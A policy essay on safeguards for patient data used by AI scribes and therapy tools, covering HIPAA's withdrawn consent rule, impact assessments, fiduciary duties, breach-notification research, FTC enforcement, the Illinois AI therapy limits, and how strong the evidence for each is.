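In 1999 HHS proposed letting hospitals, doctors and insurers use patient records for treatment, payment and running their organisations without consent, and generally barring them from asking for it. Under the final rule of December 2000, doctors, hospitals and pharmacies that treated patients directly would instead need written consent for these purposes. Each patient would sign one general permission and could later revoke it.

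The 2000 rule gave patients less control than it seemed to, because a provider could turn away anyone who refused to sign. In *Policy Misdiagnosis*, Gellman calls patient consent under this rule a myth. By Faden and Beauchamp's standard, a sick person who must sign to see a doctor is hardly making a voluntary choice.

HHS removed the requirement in August 2002, eight months before providers had to comply with it. The main reason it gave in the Federal Register (2002) was that providers often use records before they first meet a patient. A pharmacist could not have filled a new customer's prescription, or checked it for drug interactions, until the customer came in and signed. A hospital could not have used a referring doctor's information to prepare for an operation, and a cancer specialist could not have drawn up a treatment plan before the first visit. Ambulance crews would have had to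 seek patients' signatures after an emergency.

HHS also pointed to providers who are legally required to treat patients. They would have had to ask permission but could have used the records even if the patient refused. The GDPR's exemption for health care is based partly on the same point.

Many commenters wanted HHS to keep consent and fix each problem separately. HHS feared that a list of exceptions would complicate the rule and still miss some problems, which it could not then correct for at least a year. HHS also noted that California already allowed these routine disclosures without consent, and that a 1999 survey had found Californians no more worried about confidentiality than other patients. The survey is weak support, because people who do not know where their records go have little reason to worry.

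Without the consent requirement, patients depended on other parts of the rule. Providers had to give them a privacy notice and use records only in ways consistent with it. They still needed the patient's signed authorisation for uses outside the three routine purposes. HIPAA also required providers to sign contracts with suppliers that handle records for them, and in 2009 Congress made those suppliers directly answerable to HHS for some of their duties. An AI scribe vendor working for a clinic is normally one of these suppliers.

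Critics objected that patients had lost a say. A lawyer for the ACLU (2002), the civil liberties group, accused the administration of "taking power away from the patient". CBS News' *Patient Privacy Revisited* reported that Senator Edward Kennedy promised hearings and a bill to restore consent. House Democrats introduced such a bill that autumn, but it did not become law. Ten associations and nine individuals also sued, and lost in the Third Circuit's *Citizens for Health v. Leavitt* (2005). The court reasoned that the rule permitted disclosures but did not compel them, so private providers, not the government, were responsible for any intrusion on privacy. The campaign group Patient Privacy Rights (2006) reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

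HHS's argument for dropping the consent requirement in 2002 was strong for pharmacies and referrals, but it does not apply to an AI scribe. The patient is in the room before the recording starts, and the doctor can write the note without the scribe. HIPAA nevertheless treats both kinds of use alike. Nobody can measure what patients lost through the 2002 change, because the requirement never operated and there is no earlier period to compare.

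### Review before use

Regulators increasingly expect organisations to examine an AI tool before using it on anyone. Under the GDPR, a data protection impact assessment must describe the planned use of the data, explain why it is necessary, identify the risks to the people concerned and set out measures to reduce those risks. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator before starting.

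England adds a clinical safety case, a documented argument that a health IT system is safe enough to use. The manufacturer prepares safety evidence under the DCB0129 standard, and the hospital or practice assesses its own use under DCB0160. The organisation appoints a Clinical Safety Officer and keeps a hazard log of the ways the software could hurt a patient. For a scribe, one entry might be that the draft changes "does not take blood thinners" to "does take blood thinners", with the doctor's review as the control. A product could meet these standards and still have poor privacy terms, so NHS England also asks for an impact assessment.

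Canadian privacy commissioners focus on the vendor. According to Atiku, Ontario's commissioner tells health care providers to ask what the product is for, what data trained it, and how the vendor tested it and reduced its risks. The commissioner also advises caution if a vendor's terms disclaim use in "high-risk contexts", since health care is usually one. Saskatchewan's checklist covers contract terms and whether anyone has completed a privacy impact assessment.

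| Review | What it inspects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | Purpose, necessity and risks of using the data | A vendor that does not do what it promised |
| Clinical safety case | Ways the software could harm patients | Misuse of data that harms nobody's treatment |
| Ontario's vendor questions | Training data, testing, privacy and risk controls | False or incomplete answers |
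| Saskatchewan's checklist | Contract terms, privacy assessment, staff for manual notes | Changes to the product after signing |

Vetting AI scribes once for many clinics saves effort. Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health body, approved nine scribe vendors after a competition, and Manitoba strongly advises providers to choose from endorsed tools. Ontario's commissioner holds each provider responsible for its own checks, even on tools bought from an official list. A solo doctor is unlikely to discover a flaw that a national evaluation missed, so this requirement mostly determines who is blamed when a tool fails.

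A review also goes out of date as the supplier updates its software, so an organisation may be running a different version within months of approving the product. Testers at an NHS digital centre in south-west England found errors in the summaries of every AI scribe they tried, and noticed that a supplier's accuracy changed over time as the company updated its algorithms.

No study appears to have compared leaks, misuse or clinical errors between organisations that carried out these reviews and similar ones that did not. The nearest evidence is the Ontario audit, which found gaps in the vendors' paperwork. The reviews are still sensible and could plausibly help, since a buyer who reads a bad contract can refuse to sign it.

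### Data holders as fiduciaries

A fiduciary must by law act in another person's interest. Doctors and lawyers already have fiduciary duties, so a lawyer who sold a client's secrets would be liable even if the engagement letter did not mention it. Their AI vendors mostly have only the duties set by their contracts and general privacy law. If a vendor's terms allow it to train a product on de-identified transcripts, doing so probably breaks no duty to the patient.

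In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin proposed closing this gap. Balkin argued that online companies resemble professionals because people depend on them, cannot see what they do and have to trust them with sensitive information, so they should owe duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's. Because US courts accept limits on what a doctor may reveal about a patient, Balkin thought similar limits on companies could survive a free speech challenge.

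In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a duty that would forbid companies to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Consent would not excuse a breach, so the duty would protect a patient who clicked "I accept" without reading.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company that earns its money by tracking users cannot easily serve both those users and the shareholders to whom its directors already owe duties. A doctor's income does not normally depend on exploiting patients' secrets, so they thought the comparison with professionals made the companies look better than they are. They also feared that a vague duty would draw attention from stronger remedies, such as restricting the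 business model or reducing the companies' market power. Balkin replied that legislators can put the duty to users first, since directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money.

The criticism has less force against a scribe vendor than against a social network, because a vendor that charges clinics a subscription can make a profit while using recordings only to write notes. The conflict returns if the vendor also wants to use the transcripts to build other products, and it is unclear whether a general duty of loyalty would forbid this. A court might find that better transcription benefits patients, or that the company used their words for its own gain. Legislators could settle the matter with a specific rule on using transcripts for training. Nobody has measured the effect of the fiduciary proposal, because no legislature has imposed it on technology companies broadly enough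 to study.

### Breach-notification laws

The best evidence on enforcement concerns laws that require organisations to tell people when their data leak. California's took effect in 2003, and every US state had one by 2018. Legislators expected that people who received a notice could protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit, and that companies might invest in security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending notices.

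Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared US states before and after they adopted breach disclosure laws, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. Later studies with more years of data found less effect. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, estimated a 2.5 per cent reduction in identity theft for 2005 to 2017, give or take 3 points, so the true effect could be zero. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found a fall in breaches in the early years but no significant change over 2005 to 2019.

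The effect may have faded because companies that operate nationally changed their practices for everyone once a few large states had laws, so a state that legislated late would see little change. Breaches also cause only some identity theft. If they cause 11 per cent of it, as a survey cited by Bisogni and Asghari suggests, a 2.5 per cent fall overall would mean about 23 per cent less theft from breaches. The 11 per cent estimate is uncertain, so the 23 per cent figure is too.

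Vaaler and Greenwood also found no fall in the number or size of breaches. However, reported breaches are a poor measure because, as Romanosky and colleagues pointed out, the laws themselves cause companies to report more of them. This could hide a real improvement in security. Research on individual firms has found fewer breaches after the laws, along with more appointments of executives who specialise in IT.

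Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, asked which parts of the laws matter. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a mix of states that had not, weighted the mix to match the adopting state's earlier identity theft reports, and then measured how far the two diverged.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Covers encrypted data if the thief can also decrypt it | −11.5% |
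| Company must tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Fixed deadline for sending notices | −9.3% |
| Company must tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Basic duty to tell the people affected | −5.6% |
| People may sue | −3.4% |
| No exception for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

Telling a regulator about a data breach is associated with nearly twice the reduction in identity theft as telling only the people affected. Kesari suggests that this is because regulators and credit agencies have more expertise and resources than the average consumer, though the study's method cannot show exactly why their involvement helps. Publicity alone may not explain the difference, since Bisogni and Asghari found no clear further fall in identity theft where state attorneys general published breach notices.

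Identity theft reports rose where companies had to announce even breaches they judged harmless, possibly because people who receive many trivial notices stop reading them, much as they stop reading consent requests. Kesari's data cannot be used to test this explanation.

These percentages are less certain than they look. The FTC counts complaints, and many victims never complain. The data cover only about 20 years, the effects vary between states, and some states passed several provisions together, which makes it hard to attribute an effect to any one of them. Vaaler and Greenwood also looked at different types of law and found no effect for any type.

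The studies also measure only identity theft. A leaked therapy transcript can end a marriage even if nobody steals the patient's identity. The closest result for health care is in Kesari (2022), *Do data breach notification laws reduce medical identity theft?*, which covers the use of another person's details to obtain medical care. California's 2016 standards for breach notification were followed by an estimated 3.5 fewer reports of such theft per 100,000 people.

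### Whether customers punish a breach

Notification laws rely partly on companies fearing that they will lose customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this with the 2014 breach at Home Depot, in which thieves took 56 million card numbers. They studied debit card purchases at 302 stores over 20 weeks. Of these stores, 188 had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles, and the other 114 had no competitor that close. If customers had switched because of the breach, sales should have fallen more at the stores with a Lowe's nearby, but they found no such difference.

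Their sales result is imprecise, since the margin of error allows for a relative fall of about 16 per cent. The number of visits is a better guide, because its margin rules out a fall of much more than 5 per cent. The method would also miss any loss of customers that affected both groups of stores equally. Even so, patients seem unlikely to leave a doctor more readily than shoppers leave a hardware shop. Many patients have only one convenient clinic, and few know which vendor it uses.

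### Regulators' cases and inspections

Regulators can act without waiting for customers. In 2023 the FTC settled with BetterHelp, an online counselling company that had promised to keep users' health information private. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp gave Facebook, Snapchat and other companies users' email addresses and information from its health questionnaire for advertising. Without admitting wrongdoing, BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million towards refunds and to stop sharing health data for advertising. It also had to ask the recipients to delete the data.

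The ban on sharing protects users regardless of what they click, and the FTC could act without any client noticing the disclosure or hiring a lawyer. The payment was small relative to the company's revenue, which exceeded $700 million in 2021 according to the FTC's complaint. The agency's strongest tool in such cases is its power to act against deception, so a company that openly reserves the right to reuse data is harder to pursue than one that breaks a promise of privacy.

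The FTC can also order a company to delete a model trained on personal data, while an individual cannot undo that training by withdrawing consent. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos, as well as the photos of users who had closed their accounts. The same order against a scribe vendor would require it to delete the models trained on patients' data.

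Such orders change what one company does, but there is little evidence of how they affect others. Inspections at least show how far practice falls short of duty. HHS audited 166 health care providers and insurers and 41 of their suppliers in 2016 and 2017. According to its *2016–2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), only 14 per cent of the providers and insurers and 17 per cent of the suppliers substantially met their duty to analyse risks to electronic records. Most of these organisations could still have shown a patient a privacy notice.

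Evidence that inspection improves conduct comes from other fields. Romanosky and colleagues cite Jin and Leslie's finding that restaurants' hygiene scores rose and food-borne illness fell when customers could see inspection results. Hydari and colleagues cite work showing that firms improved their security after being told about their own weaknesses. An inspector with access to an AI vendor's system could check its retention settings at least as easily as a kitchen. But a patient would need the clinic to act on the vendor's grade, whereas diners can act on a restaurant's grade themselves.

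### Prohibition and its costs

A legislature can also forbid a use. The Illinois limits on therapists' use of AI apply even if the client consents, and the state bars companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional provides it. These rules protect clients who would consent without considering the risks, but they also stop clients who understand the risks and want the service.

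Some of those clients would probably benefit. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) compared adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks with people on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average among users with depression, considerably more than in the comparison group. Researchers built Therabot for this purpose and monitored its conversations for safety, so the result may not apply to other chatbots. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, though waiting is the real alternative for many people who cannot find or afford a therapist.

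Nobody has yet measured whether the Illinois ban prevents more harm than it causes. Because of the ban, some residents may see a human therapist, some may go without therapy, and some may lose confidentiality by confiding in a general-purpose chatbot, with no professional involved and weaker promises about their data.

A narrower ban takes less away from clients. BetterHelp's users still get counselling when the company cannot share their health data with advertisers. Likewise, under a rule against training AI on identifiable consultations, patients would still get the doctor's full attention and an accurate note. The rule could slow improvements for patients whom current tools serve badly, such as those whose accents the software often mishears. Vendors could recruit and pay volunteers to provide recordings, so the companies that profit from the data would bear the cost.

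### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the safeguards by how well researchers have shown that they reduce harm to the people whose data an organisation holds.

| Rank | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breach notification, especially to a regulator | Measured: estimates run from no effect to about 10 per cent fewer identity theft reports |
| 2 | Inspection with published results | Measured in restaurants; plausible for AI vendors |
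| 3 | Regulators' orders | They bind the company concerned; deterrence of others is plausible |
| 4 | Prohibition | It removes the use where people obey it; net benefit unmeasured |
| 5 | Impact assessments, safety cases and vendor checks | Plausible; audits found gaps in how organisations carry them out |
| 6 | Fiduciary duties for vendors | An argument, with no results yet |

HIPAA's duties as a whole are missing from the ranking because nobody can observe the same clinics under the consent rule that HHS withdrew.

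This ranking reflects how strong the evidence for each measure is, which may not match how much the measure protects clients. Breach notification ranks first because its effect could be measured: the 50 states adopted it at different times, and the FTC was already counting complaints. Yet it helps a client only after their data have been exposed. A ban on secondary use could easily protect more people, but it would rank lower because nobody has collected the figures. Health authorities could start collecting evidence through the reviews they already require. They could inspect the AI scribe settings of randomly chosen clinics, checking how long recordings are kept and whether training on the data is turned off, and a year later compare those clinics with ones they had not inspected.
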